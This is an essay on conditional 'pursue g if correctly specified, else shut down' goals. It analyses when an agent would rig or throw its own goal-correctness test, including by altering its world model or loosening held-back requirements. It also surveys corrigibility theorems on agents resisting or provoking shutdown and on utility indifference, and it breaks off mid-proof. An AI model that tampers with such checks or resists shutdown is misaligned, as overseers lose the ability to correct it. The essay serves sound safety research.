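# Incentives to Rig or Throw a Goal-Correctness Test under Conditional Goals

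## A goal that applies only if it was correctly specified

A conditional goal is one that an agent pursues only if some statement about the world is true. One such goal, proposed in 2025 as a safeguard for advanced AI, is to pursue g if g is correctly specified and otherwise shut down. Here g is the goal specification, the goal as the designers wrote it down, which may contain a loophole they did not notice. The agent runs a test to find out whether g is correctly specified. Because the result determines what the agent does next, the agent may well have a stake in it. The agent *rigs* the test if it acts so that the test passes whether or not g is correctly specified, which lets an agent with a faulty goal carry on. It *throws* the test if it acts so that the test fails either way, which makes an agent shut down even if its goal was correctly specified.

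Jeremy Gillen made this proposal in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, which he published on the online forum LessWrong on 22 January 2025. He had previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that he had found no earlier discussion of the idea and was posting it because it was likely to have some fatal flaws.

### Why a strong optimizer finds the loophole

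The scheme is a response to a problem called edge instantiation. Suppose designers give an AI a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and the AI searches for the outcome with the highest number. LessWrong's *Edge instantiation*, an encyclopedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, hypothesizes that for most utility functions people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of possible solutions and looks weirdly extreme to humans. For example, Bill Hibbard suggested training AIs to make humans smile, and Yudkowsky replied that the real result would be a universe full of tiny molecular smiley faces. The AI could do this without malice, because the score counts faces regardless of size and making each one as small as possible allows the most faces.

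In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described a general pattern in which a system whose objective depends on only k of the n variables it can affect will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. This is fairly clear when the objective is to get as much as possible of something. It is less clear when the objective is only to reach some ordinary, plausible value, and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises the question of why an agent would go to extremes to achieve something modest.

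The answer lies in how such agents choose. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes each action open to it, multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the largest sum. Suppose the agent has the modest task of getting four buckets of water into a cauldron, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. A fifth bucket adds no utility. Pouring in four buckets and stopping might succeed with probability 99.9%, for an expected utility of 0.999. Building a crowd of helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or somebody removes water, might succeed with probability 99.99%, for an expected utility of 0.9999. The agent therefore builds the helpers, which flood the workshop.

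Forbidding one particular excess does not help much, because the highest-scoring plan under the new rule is extreme in another way. In an example from LessWrong, the designers add a rule that the agent may move no more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds a few light helpers, which build more helpers, which flood the room.

Gillen treats all this as basically the same phenomenon as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people or machines optimize for it. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* illustrates it with the story of a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it produced and began making large numbers of tiny, useless ones. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Gillen mainly has two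 of their four variants in mind. In the extremal variant, selection for the proxy leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a gauge reads too low in winds above its design tolerance. In the causal variant, the intervention itself breaks the relationship. For example, a planner who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may change the wind enough to make the model wrong.

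Gillen and a commenter on his post disagreed about how far real systems behave like this. Gillen thought that the language models of the time did not really cause edge instantiation, perhaps because their training pulls them towards normal behaviour. The commenter answered with cases from the video game Minecraft. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, asked to collect wood, had taken it from somebody's house. Claude, asked to protect a player, had kept building walls around the player whenever monsters came near, which kept the monsters out but made the game much less fun. Gillen granted the general point, but suspected that the house incident had more to do with how little of the game the model could observe. He was concerned about more inventive systems, which can find plans that nobody thought to rule out.

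### Holding back part of the goal

Machine learning has a similar problem, overfitting, and a standard way to detect it. A model overfits when it learns an odd rule that matches its training examples but fails on new ones. Engineers therefore keep part of their data, called the validation set, out of training. If the model also does well on the validation set, that is good evidence that it has learned something general, because it was never adjusted to fit that data. Gillen proposes to do the same with goals.

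The obstacle is that a goal usually has no redundant parts to set aside. An engineer can set aside some examples from a large dataset because the model doesn't need them all, but a goal such as "a hot cup of coffee should be in front of me in five minutes" is a single short requirement. So the designer must first specify the goal in several ways, describing the outcome itself, the kind of plan that ought to lead to it, and the consequences that ought to follow from it, each at several levels of detail, until the requirements overlap heavily.

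Gillen's longer example is an AI that must copy a strawberry exactly down to the level of cells, though not of molecules. The designer writes down how the copy should look to an ordinary camera, what its chemical make-up should be in each small volume of space, and how many cells of which types should sit where. Further requirements limit the energy and materials that the plan may use, forbid self-copying nanomachines at any stage, and call for no effect on the world outside the room, down to the biomass within 100 kilometres. The designer then sets aside three items: the cell count, the ban on nanomachines and the list of outside effects. The optimizer receives everything else. The designer expects the remainder to be enough for a safe result, but cannot be confident that a powerful optimizer would find no exploit in it. (Somebody would also have to translate these statements into the terms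 in which the AI represents the world. Gillen notes that nobody quite knows how to do that, and sets the difficulty aside.)

The coffee example is easier to keep in view. The optimizer gets one requirement, that in five minutes the user has hot coffee on the desk. Among the items that the designer holds back are these:

- no loud noises occur in the house during the next five minutes
- the number of people in the house stays the same
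- everyone in the vicinity spends roughly as much money as before
- the water boils in the kitchen kettle

The optimizer receives the goal specification, g, while the designer withholds the validation goal, q. The test checks whether a plan made purely for g also satisfies q.

Suppose the optimizer, seeking the last fraction of a per cent, plans to boil the kettle and also to call in every neighbour who owns a coffee machine, in case the kettle fails. The plan satisfies g about as well as any plan could, but it fails q because the house would fill with people. The designers learn that g was unsafe as written, before the plan is carried out.

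If q contains only things that the designers care about, a failure shows that g leaves out something that matters. A pass shows only that this plan meets the requirements in q, and the test will not detect a loophole that both g and q leave open. Gillen says that the method is not foolproof and depends on very careful hand-crafting of both parts. Designers who rework g after each failure until some version passes are in effect training on the validation set, which spoils the test just as it does in machine learning. Gillen considers the main weakness to be that a clever planner that knows about the check will treat it as an obstacle and look for a way around it.

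### Unexpected solutions that people would like

People would build a powerful planner to get plans they could not have written themselves, but a test that stops strange plans may also stop brilliant ones. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, raised this objection in the comments on *Detect Goodhart and shut down*. He argued that people call a plan a clever out-of-the-box solution when they are happy with how it turned out and Goodharting when they are sad about it, but that the two do not differ in structure. A system that reliably blocks Goodharting will therefore block clever solutions too. He called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of usefulness accepted for the sake of safety, and thought it might be worth accepting.

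Gillen replied that a plan that Goodharts differs in structure from a good surprise. It exploits a gap between the goal specification and what the designers want, and more information about what they want can reveal that gap. A good surprise will pass as long as the validation goal contains only things that people actually want. Constraints beyond what anybody wants would bring back the tax.

Byrnes then distinguished between two ways of adding requirements. A designer who adds a requirement only because they expect a solution to look that way rules out unexpected solutions. A designer avoids this harm by adding requirements that seem redundant, giving some to the planner, and letting a violation of the others trigger a shutdown. Byrnes thought this second practice was even better if a shutdown led the institution to respond, for example by rethinking the design. He compared it with Richard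 Feynman's 1986 description of how the space shuttle's software was tested. An independent group tested the software adversarially, and everyone treated an error found at that late stage as very serious and studied how it had arisen. He read Gillen's post as mostly an example of the good practice with a little of the bad, and Gillen agreed.

The coffee list supports that reading. The user wants quiet, and Gillen defended that item by arguing that if the first plan for making coffee is also noisy, something has gone badly wrong in the specification. But most people who ask for coffee do not care whether a kettle boils the water, and a planner that found a good machine down the hall would fail the test for no reason its user would endorse. Gillen's answer to the objection therefore holds only if somebody has removed from the validation goal every requirement about method that the user does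 not care about. That is harder than it sounds, because the expectations that are easiest for a designer to write down are often about method.

### Making the goal depend on the result

So far, the test has been something the designers use. Gillen goes further and builds it into what the agent wants, so that the agent itself has reason to shut down if it learns that its goal has a loophole.

He uses what he calls a fact-conditional goal for this, meaning one whose content depends on whether some fact holds. One of his examples is "if God exists I want to obey God else maximize my own happiness". If God exists, someone with this goal wants to obey God for its own sake, not as a means to happiness. The fact need not be related to the aims. An agent could want diamonds if all swans are white and knowledge otherwise, which would be odd but not incoherent.

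Such goals fit within the standard theory of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, on the condition that the fact forms part of the description of each outcome. Write x for what happens in the world and h for the fact. The agent's utility is then

U(x, h) = U₁(x) if h is true, and U₂(x) if h is false.

Two worlds in which the same cup of coffee arrives on the same desk count as different outcomes if h is true in one and false in the other, and the agent may value them very differently. Leaving h out of the description would remove information the agent needs. When a commenter asked what the goal looks like as a ranking of outcomes, Gillen replied that the desired behaviour disappears if outcomes are described only by g and shutdown.

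In Gillen's scheme, h is the statement that g is correctly specified, and the conditional goal u is "g if h, else shutdown". Shutdown is a natural choice for the fallback, because a fallback that was hard to specify could be misspecified just as g could. *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, a separate proposal for agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, lists among shutdown's advantages that it is an easier goal to define and that an agent can reach it without dangerous intermediate steps.

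Gillen describes the scheme as a patch for Goodharting that engineers could apply only to an AI whose inner workings they already understood well. He does not claim to have solved corrigibility, the broader problem of building an AI that accepts correction from the people in charge of it.

### How the agent runs the test

Gillen gives a semi-formal version that treats an advanced AI as two components, a simplification he considers adequate. The world model, WM, takes a plan and a goal and returns true if the plan achieves the goal, and false otherwise. The optimizer, O, takes the world model and a goal and returns a plan that achieves the goal. So O(WM, g) is a plan for g, and WM(p, q) is true if plan p meets the held-back requirements, q.

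The designers add a variable h to the world model to represent whether g is correctly specified. They connect h to one question: if O(WM, g) ran right now and produced a plan p, would WM(p, q) be true? A yes counts as evidence for correct specification and a no as evidence against it. Nothing else should be able to change what the agent believes about h.

The agent begins by calling O(WM, u), that is, by planning for the whole conditional goal. It does not yet know whether h is true, and what it wants depends on the answer, so the plan it arrives at has a fork in it and an early step whose purpose is to find out which branch to take. That step is to execute

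WM(O(WM, g), q)

which one reads from the inside out. The inner call is a second planning run, the tested planner, which receives g alone, with no mention of q or of shutdown. The outer call checks the plan from that run against q. If the verdict is true, the agent goes on to the part of its own plan that pursues g. If it is false, the agent shuts down. In the coffee case the inner call returns the plan with the neighbours, the outer call finds more people in the house than before, and the agent switches itself off without having made any coffee.

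The agent does not have to carry out the plan that it tests. After a pass, it executes the rest of its first plan, which it made for u. The tested plan shows how a strong optimizer pursues g when nothing else guides it. The algorithm has no step to ensure that the agent's own way of pursuing g resembles the tested plan, so a pass is reassuring only to the extent that the two planning runs would find and use the same loopholes.

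Gillen has the agent run the check, although it might seem simpler to keep the agent away from it and use a human or a separate program. He does so because he hopes to extend the scheme to agents that plan as they go. Such an agent might notice only halfway through a task that a held-back requirement is about to fail, and it should then want to stop without anyone having to catch it.

That choice also means that the agent running the test has a stake in the result. An agent able to run the tested planner may also be able to tamper with it. To rig the test, it might give the planner an altered world model in which only a harmless plan appears to work, or loosen the requirements in q until the plan with the neighbours satisfies them. To throw the test, it might add a requirement to q that no plan could meet. Gillen calls the incentive to do such things an incentive to "manage the news", and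 the scheme relies on the agent not having it. His main defence is to have the agent treat h as a settled fact that its actions cannot change. He adds that an agent with this goal needs the true result to know what to do next. In case the defence fails, he proposes setting the utility of shutdown higher than that of continuing.

Gillen writes that if the agent does treat h as something it can influence, it will push in whichever direction it values more. The conditional goal alone does not determine that direction, because it specifies what the agent wants when h is true and when h is false, but not how the utility of pursuing g after a pass compares with the utility of shutting down after a fail.

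## How the value of shutdown decides which way the agent pushes

The pursuit value, V, is the utility the agent expects from pursuing g after a pass. The shutdown value, s, is the utility it assigns to shutting down after a fail. In the easiest case to analyse, the agent's payoff depends only on the test's result. It gets V after a pass and s after a fail, whether or not g is correctly specified. Gillen does not want his agent to work this way, but it will if his main defence fails and the agent treats h as something it can influence.

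### When tampering pays

Let r be the probability that the test passes if the agent leaves it alone. The agent's expected utility is then

rV + (1 − r)s

Suppose the agent has some way of rigging the test that raises the probability of a pass by d. Using it costs the agent c, which covers the time, energy and computation it could have spent on something else. Its expected utility becomes

(r + d)V + (1 − r − d)s − c

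The difference between the two lines is d(V − s) − c, so the agent rigs the test when d(V − s) is greater than c. If throwing the test lowers the probability of a pass by the same d and also subtracts c from the agent's expected value, the difference is d(s − V) − c, and the agent throws the test when d(s − V) is greater than c. When V and s differ by no more than c/d, the agent gains nothing from either kind of tampering and leaves the test alone.

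An agent values passing the test at V = 10 and has an even chance of passing. Tampering can shift that chance by d = 0.3 in either direction, but reduces the agent's payoff by c = 1. If shutdown is worth s = 4, an honest test has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Rigging the test raises this to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 7.8, so the agent rigs it. If s = 16, an honest test has an expected value of 13. Throwing the test raises this to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 16 − 1 = 13.8, so the agent throws it. The agent has no reason to tamper when s is within c/d ≈ 3.3 of V, which is between about 6.7 and 13.3.

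This safe band narrows as tampering gets cheaper:

| Cost of tampering (c) | Values of s at which the agent leaves the test alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 to 13.3 |
| 0.3 | 9 to 11 |
| 0.03 | 9.9 to 10.1 |
| 0 | exactly 10 |

Neither condition depends on the probability r or on whether g is correctly specified. An agent that expects to pass gains as much from a given shift in probability as one that expects to fail, although it may have less room to make the shift, since a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 0.3. With s = 4, the agent rigs the test whether its goal is sound or faulty, which does little damage if the goal is sound but removes the safeguard if it is faulty. With s = 16, even an agent with a sound goal shuts down without doing any work.

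A capable agent will probably have several ways to tamper, and the width of the band depends on the one with the lowest ratio of utility lost to change in probability. Suppose the agent in the example finds a second method that shifts the probability by only 0.02 but reduces the agent's utility by only 0.01. The ratio is 0.5, so even this weak method shrinks the band to between 9.5 and 10.5.

Designers can try to widen the band by making tampering take more resources. In Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a toy agent that makes cars can press its own stop button or disable it. If either action takes resources away from making cars, the loss suppresses both. Holtman thinks it is typically not very difficult to build an advanced agent and its button so that pressing or disabling the button takes substantial physical resources. This approach is more promising for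 a physical button than for Gillen's test, where a small change to the inputs might be enough to loosen a requirement in q.

Removing its shutdown button may even benefit an agent slightly, because the agent might find another use for the button's physical or computational resources, as Ryan Carey points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a design in which an AI learns what people want from how they behave.) Setting s exactly equal to V does not stop such an agent. Carey adds that if an agent is exactly indifferent, its choice is often undefined, meaning its utilities give it no reason either to tamper or not to.

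### Two theorems about a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues ran into the same trade-off ten years before Gillen's post, in *Corrigibility* (2015). They asked how to design an agent that shuts down when its programmers press a shutdown button but has no incentive to prevent or cause the press. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again.

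If the programmers don't press the button, the agent's utility function scores outcomes by U_N, their first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals. If they do press it, the agent gets a constant, c_high, for shutting down and a lower constant, c_low, for doing anything else. Any c_high above c_low makes the agent shut down once the programmers have pressed the button, but how c_high compares with U_N affects what the agent does beforehand. If pressing the button is treated as the test failing, c_high is the shutdown value s, and the utility available under U_N is the pursuit value V.

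Theorem 1 concerns an action that makes a press less likely but lowers U_N, such as deceiving the programmers. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent prefers this action to its default if c_high is below some threshold. Theorem 2 concerns an action that lowers U_N but makes a press more likely, which the agent prefers if c_high is above a threshold.

The proof compares expected utilities, as before, but charges the cost only if the button stays unpressed. The cost is a loss by the standard of U_N, and after a press the agent no longer scores outcomes by U_N. In the letters used here, the manipulating agent expects

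(r + d)(V − c) + (1 − r − d)s

This exceeds the default, rV + (1 − r)s, when s is less than V − c − rc/d. With the example's numbers, the threshold rises from 6.7 to about 7.3. The proof of Theorem 2 follows the same steps, and its threshold is now V + (r − d)c/d, or about 10.7, down from 13.3.

The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one. An agent that throws a test will probably shut down, and if it does, whatever it gave up to throw the test no longer matters to it. If it can make failure certain, so that d equals r, it can ignore that loss entirely and will throw the test whenever s is even slightly greater than V. Making the agent sacrifice a lot of value under g to tamper therefore protects much better against rigging than against throwing.

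The two cases also differ in who produces the result. Humans decide whether to press a button, so an agent that wants to change the outcome has to deceive them, obstruct them or gain access to the button. Gillen's agent runs the test itself and could change the result without involving anyone else. This avoids manipulating people but makes the tampering easier to miss. Soares and colleagues note that some actions that take extra effort and make a press less likely are innocent. For example, an agent might work harder to ensure that a new subagent accepts correction, which reassures its programmers. Gillen's test leaves less room for innocent influence, because almost anything the agent does to shift the odds is tampering, apart from correcting a real error in the world model.

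Soares and colleagues balance the two sides by setting

c_high = max U_N(a₁, button unpressed, a₂)

where the maximum runs over everything the agent could do before and after it observes the button. Shutdown is then worth exactly as much as the best the agent could achieve by carrying on, or s = V. They add that if manipulation is costly, a value close to this one may suffice, and that the value has to move closer as the cost falls, just as the table above shows.

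The designers choose s once, but V keeps changing. They may not know V when they build the agent. Even if they do, the agent may later win the lottery, which raises the value it expects from continuing and gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown. A loss gives it a reason to cause its shutdown. Suppose that s and V both start at 10, and d and c are as before. If V rises to 18, rigging the test gains the agent 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 1.4. If V falls to 4, throwing it gains the agent 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8. Soares and colleagues went on to examine a compensation term that recalculates the value of shutdown as the agent's prospects change.

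### Doing harm to bring about shutdown

Soares and colleagues call throwing the test potentially very dangerous, even though it ends with the agent switched off. Programmers press a shutdown button when they see the system do something bad, so an agent that highly values shutdown but cannot press the button itself might do harm on purpose to get them to press it.

A badly chosen value of shutdown, s, seems less dangerous if the agent can throw its own test, because it can then shut itself down without involving anyone else. But designers who worry about rigging will try to protect the test against all interference. If they succeed, an agent that values shutdown above pursuit will still have an incentive to be shut down, and the easiest way left may be to alarm the people in charge.

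The loss the agent will accept to change the test's result depends on the gap between the two values. By the inequality, it will accept any loss of utility up to d(s − V). If s = 1,000, V = 10 and d = 0.3, it will accept a loss of up to 297, almost thirty times what it could get from pursuing its goal. Harm to people counts towards that loss only if the agent's utility function includes it.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers agents whose primary goal is shutdown and lists other ways this could go wrong. Such an agent might shut itself down by blowing up the world. It might first launch several other powerful AI systems to make sure its shutdown really succeeds. If it could not yet shut itself down, it might gather power or rearrange the world until it could. In these cases the agent eventually achieves its goal, and the damage comes from what it does to get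 there.

An agent can prefer shutdown without assigning it a high value. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design in which every state gives a negative reward except the shutdown state, which gives zero. An optimal agent that knows its environment heads for shutdown, because zero is the best it can get. The agent prefers shutdown whenever s is greater than V, so designers who use penalties to make an agent careful could create this preference by accident.

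### One shutdown value for many plans

The lottery example concerns an agent whose luck changes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more general argument with Gillen in the comments on *Detect Goodhart and shut down*. It starts from the fact that a useful agent must value some plans more than others.

Suppose the agent would rather have plan A+ pass than plan A. In the coffee example, A might be making instant coffee and A+ brewing it fresh. Designers who want the agent to have no preference between shutdown and either plan can achieve this for at most one of them, because the agent prefers A+ to A. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A, it must prefer A+ to shutdown, and it might try to raise the probability that A+ passes. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A+, it must prefer shutdown to A, and it might try to lower the probability that A passes.

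The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it likes X at least as much as Y. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent between them, which means it values them exactly equally. Transitivity requires that if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. Together, these assumptions allow all the options to be placed in a single ranking, with ties. Shutdown has only one place in that ranking, and A and A+ have different places, so shutdown can tie with at most one of them.

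Because tampering has a cost, s need not equal V exactly to keep the agent from tampering. With d = 0.3 and c = 1 as before, let A be worth 10 and A+ be worth 18. The safe band for s runs from 6.7 to 13.3 for A and from 14.7 to 21.3 for A+. The bands do not overlap, so no single s is safe for both. At the midpoint, s = 14, an agent that can only carry out A gains 0.2 by throwing the test, and an agent that can carry out A+ gains 0.2 by rigging it.

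In general, s must be at least the highest plan value minus c/d and at most the lowest plan value plus c/d. Some number satisfies both conditions only if

highest plan value − lowest plan value ≤ 2c/d

In the example, the plans differ by 8, which exceeds the limit of 6.7. If the penalty for tampering were 0.1, the limit would fall to 0.67.

On a single occasion, an agent with both plans available would choose A+, so only the value of its best plan matters. This is why Soares and colleagues can balance their model with one number. But an agent that works for more than one morning will sometimes find that the fresh coffee has run out. To choose s, the designers would therefore have to know the range of values that the best available plan takes across all the situations in which the agent might run the test.

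Designers also can't solve this problem by measuring utility in smaller units. Dividing every utility by ten also divides the utility the agent loses by tampering, so its choices stay the same. They could shrink only the differences between plans, but then the agent would put less effort into finding A+ when A was already available, and people build such agents for that effort.

### Thornley's three theorems

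Thornley described his argument about A and A+ as basically one of three results he had already proved. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) tried to show how hard it is to build useful agents that respond to a shutdown button and otherwise leave it alone. His theorems cover a wider class of agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues do, because his do not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

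He uses the word trajectory for a whole sequence of states and actions, and lottery for a set of probabilities over trajectories, as the agent believes them to be. The First Theorem applies to situations in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the probability of a press. They do not affect what follows if the button is pressed or if it is not, so tampering uses up no resources. The theorem has six conditions:

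- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses those predictions to work out which lottery each present action gives it.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not care, in itself, whether it tried to manipulate the button.
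- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one part to the other makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher probability of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects after a press, and will reliably try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. The proof treats each action as a lottery between those two prospects. Under Better Chances, the agent chooses whichever action gives the prospect it prefers the highest probability. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table above, where the agent gives up nothing by tampering, so even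 a slight preference determines which way it pushes. Thornley reaches this result without assigning a number to either prospect.

The Second Theorem shows how hard it is for an agent to have no such preference. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Under these conditions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, then any option it ranks above one it also ranks above the other, and any option it ranks below one it also ranks below the other. This is because Completeness makes the lack of preference exact indifference, and Transitivity then extends the agent's preferences about X to Y, and those about Y to X.

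Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one. The agent can lack a preference between each short run and at most one long run, so it can lack a preference in at most six pairs. In the other thirty or more, it prefers one run to the other, and by the First Theorem it will try to manipulate the button if doing so shifts probability between them. Thornley grants that the example is simplified, since an agent could be useful without ranking every run so neatly. He argues that the conclusion still holds because any agent with many preferences among runs of the same length will also have many among runs of different lengths.

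The Third Theorem brings back the cost of tampering. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for a trajectory that gives the agent utility i now and j later, and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ for one in which it gets i now and then shuts down. (The full statement allows further steps before, between and after.) A patient agent will give up something now for enough later. Its patience in a given case consists of two preferences:

- it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩
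- it prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

Here e is the amount at stake now, and ke and le are the amounts at stake later. The other conditions are Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and Pareto Indifference, which requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories that have the same utilities at each step and the same time of shutdown. It follows that at least one of these is true:

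- the agent prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it will give up e now to avoid shutdown later
- the agent prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it will give up e now to have shutdown later

This follows from how the agent ranks ⟨i, j⟩ against ⟨i, shutdown⟩. If it prefers to continue, it prefers the improved version ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ even more. If it prefers shutdown, it also prefers shutdown to the worsened version. If it is exactly indifferent, both conclusions hold. Making shutdown equal in value to one plan therefore doesn't help, because the agent can usually give up a little now for a better plan later, which it prefers to shutdown.

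In Thornley's example, an agent of even modest patience should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it also thinks that spending a step discovering nothing before it shuts down is no better or worse than shutting down at once, it would rather discover nothing now and 101 facts later than discover 50 facts now and shut down. It will therefore divert all the resources that would have produced the 50 facts into preventing shutdown. More patient agents would give up more immediate discoveries to prevent it.

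The safe band exists because tampering has a downside for the agent. The Third Theorem suggests that the agents people most want, those that plan well ahead, will often find tampering worthwhile anyway, which would limit the protection the band can offer. Thornley considers making agents impatient by giving them less reward for later achievements. He thinks this is promising but expects any degree of impatience to make the agent less useful.

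### Whether a dislike of tampering would help

We can be sure that an agent will not manipulate its button only if we are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley finds no condition that engineers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly prevent manipulation, though he has since argued for dropping completeness. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. The natural condition to target is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Designers could train the agent to dislike tampering itself, which amounts to adding a penalty to c in the inequality.

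Thornley worries that training might make the agent dislike only the particular tricks that came up in training, not tampering in general. Thornley also worries that a dislike strong enough in training could give way when the agent later found an unusually large opportunity. Soares and colleagues had a related worry that explicit penalties give the agent a reason to look for methods outside the designers' definition. In Gillen's test, a penalty for editing q would leave the agent free to alter the world model instead.

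Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that agents may be safer than the First Theorem suggests, because the theorem leaves out how a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat whatever is in his mouth, but he drops it when asked. An artificial agent might likewise prefer to keep running, yet prefer to shut down once asked. The request is evidence that continuing could end in catastrophe, so the agent should assign continuing a lower expected value. An agent that cares about human preferences also has a reason not to defy the request, and so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without any special training. Thorstad argues that the theorem needs further assumptions, about how little competent agents know or care about what people want, to support the claim that it is hard to build such agents that would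 let people shut them down before an existential catastrophe.

The objection has some force against the theorem as an argument about buttons, but it is less reassuring about Gillen's test. Nobody asks the agent for anything before it runs the test, so it has no request to learn from. It may also have no reason to treat a loophole as bad news, because V measures success by g as the designers wrote it, and a loophole can raise V. Suppose s = 8 and the best plan for a sound goal is worth 10. Rigging would gain the agent 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4, so it leaves the test alone. If g has a loophole that raises the value of the best plan to 18, rigging gains the agent 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so the same shutdown value no longer deters it from rigging the test.

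## Compensating the agent so that passing and failing are worth the same

A fixed shutdown value fails because the pursuit value keeps changing. With utility indifference, the designers adjust the agent's utilities so that it expects the same utility from either outcome of an event. For a goal-correctness test, they would add a compensation term to the shutdown branch and have the software recalculate it as the agent's prospects change, so that the shutdown value changes with the pursuit value.

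Gillen does not use this method. In the comments on *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, he called solutions of this kind unnatural and said they create other problems. Work on shutdown buttons revealed most of those problems. They also apply to his test, and some are worse there.

### From a detonator to a change of goal

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do this. But the designers can't set the two values equal by hand, because they would need to know the utility of defection. If they knew that, they would set it to zero or minus infinity instead.

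Armstrong's solution works without anyone understanding the AI's utility function. A random event X, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the explosives go off, and the designers make it very likely that they do. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to X. Let E₁ be those in which the explosives go off and E₀ those in which they don't, and let U(E) be the expected utility within a set of worlds. In every world in E₁, the AI's original utility u becomes

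u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

and in E₀ nothing changes. Subtracting U(E₁) cancels what the AI expected from being blown up, and adding U(E₀) puts in its place what the AI expected from surviving. If a history promises 50 for survival and 5 for an explosion, each explosion world gains 45. Every history has its own correction, so good luck before X raises both sides equally.

One could instead try to make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, argues against this because the idea that nobody will ever press it is hard to define in basic terms, and because false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have dangerous and unpredictable effects. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* adds that such an AI would still prefer one result to the other, so it might act to change its own prior. Indifference leaves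 the AI's beliefs accurate, although the AI behaves just like one that thinks an explosion is impossible. If the designers instead gave the survival worlds the value of the explosion worlds, the AI would behave as though the explosion were certain.

The 2015 paper extends the method from explosions to changes of goal. An agent that maximizes u receives a signal to maximize v from then on. When it switches, its utility becomes

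v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

plus constants left over from any earlier switches. The signal passes through a random event that has an infinitesimal chance of blocking it, so that "no switch" remains a real possibility with a definite expected value. Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a pure maximizer of u before the switch and of v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the switch or hastening it. A conditional goal appears to need exactly this, with g in place of u and shutdown in place of v.

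### The compensation term and what it achieves

Soares and colleagues fitted the method to their model of a shutdown button. U_N is still the programmers' possibly flawed goal. U_S now stands for any utility function that rewards proper shutdown, and it can take account of what the agent did before the press, such as building a machine that ignores the button. The combined utility is U_N if the button stays unpressed, and U_S + f(a₁) if the programmers press it, where a₁ is the agent's first action and

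f(a₁) = E[U_N | unpressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The first part is a bonus that makes up for what the agent would have achieved without the press, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to get from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. Each possible first action has its own value of f. An agent that acts and observes many times needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.

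When the agent chooses its second action, its first is already fixed, so the penalty f is a constant added equally to every remaining option and can't change which is best. After seeing a press, the agent therefore picks the option that scores highest on U_S, which is to shut down (Theorem 3). This keeps the definition of f from being circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which in turn depends on a utility function that contains f.

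Theorem 4 concerns what the agent does before that. Of any two first actions, it prefers the one with the higher expected U_N on the assumption that the button stays unpressed. To prove this, write out what the agent expects after a press:

E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | unpressed; a₁]

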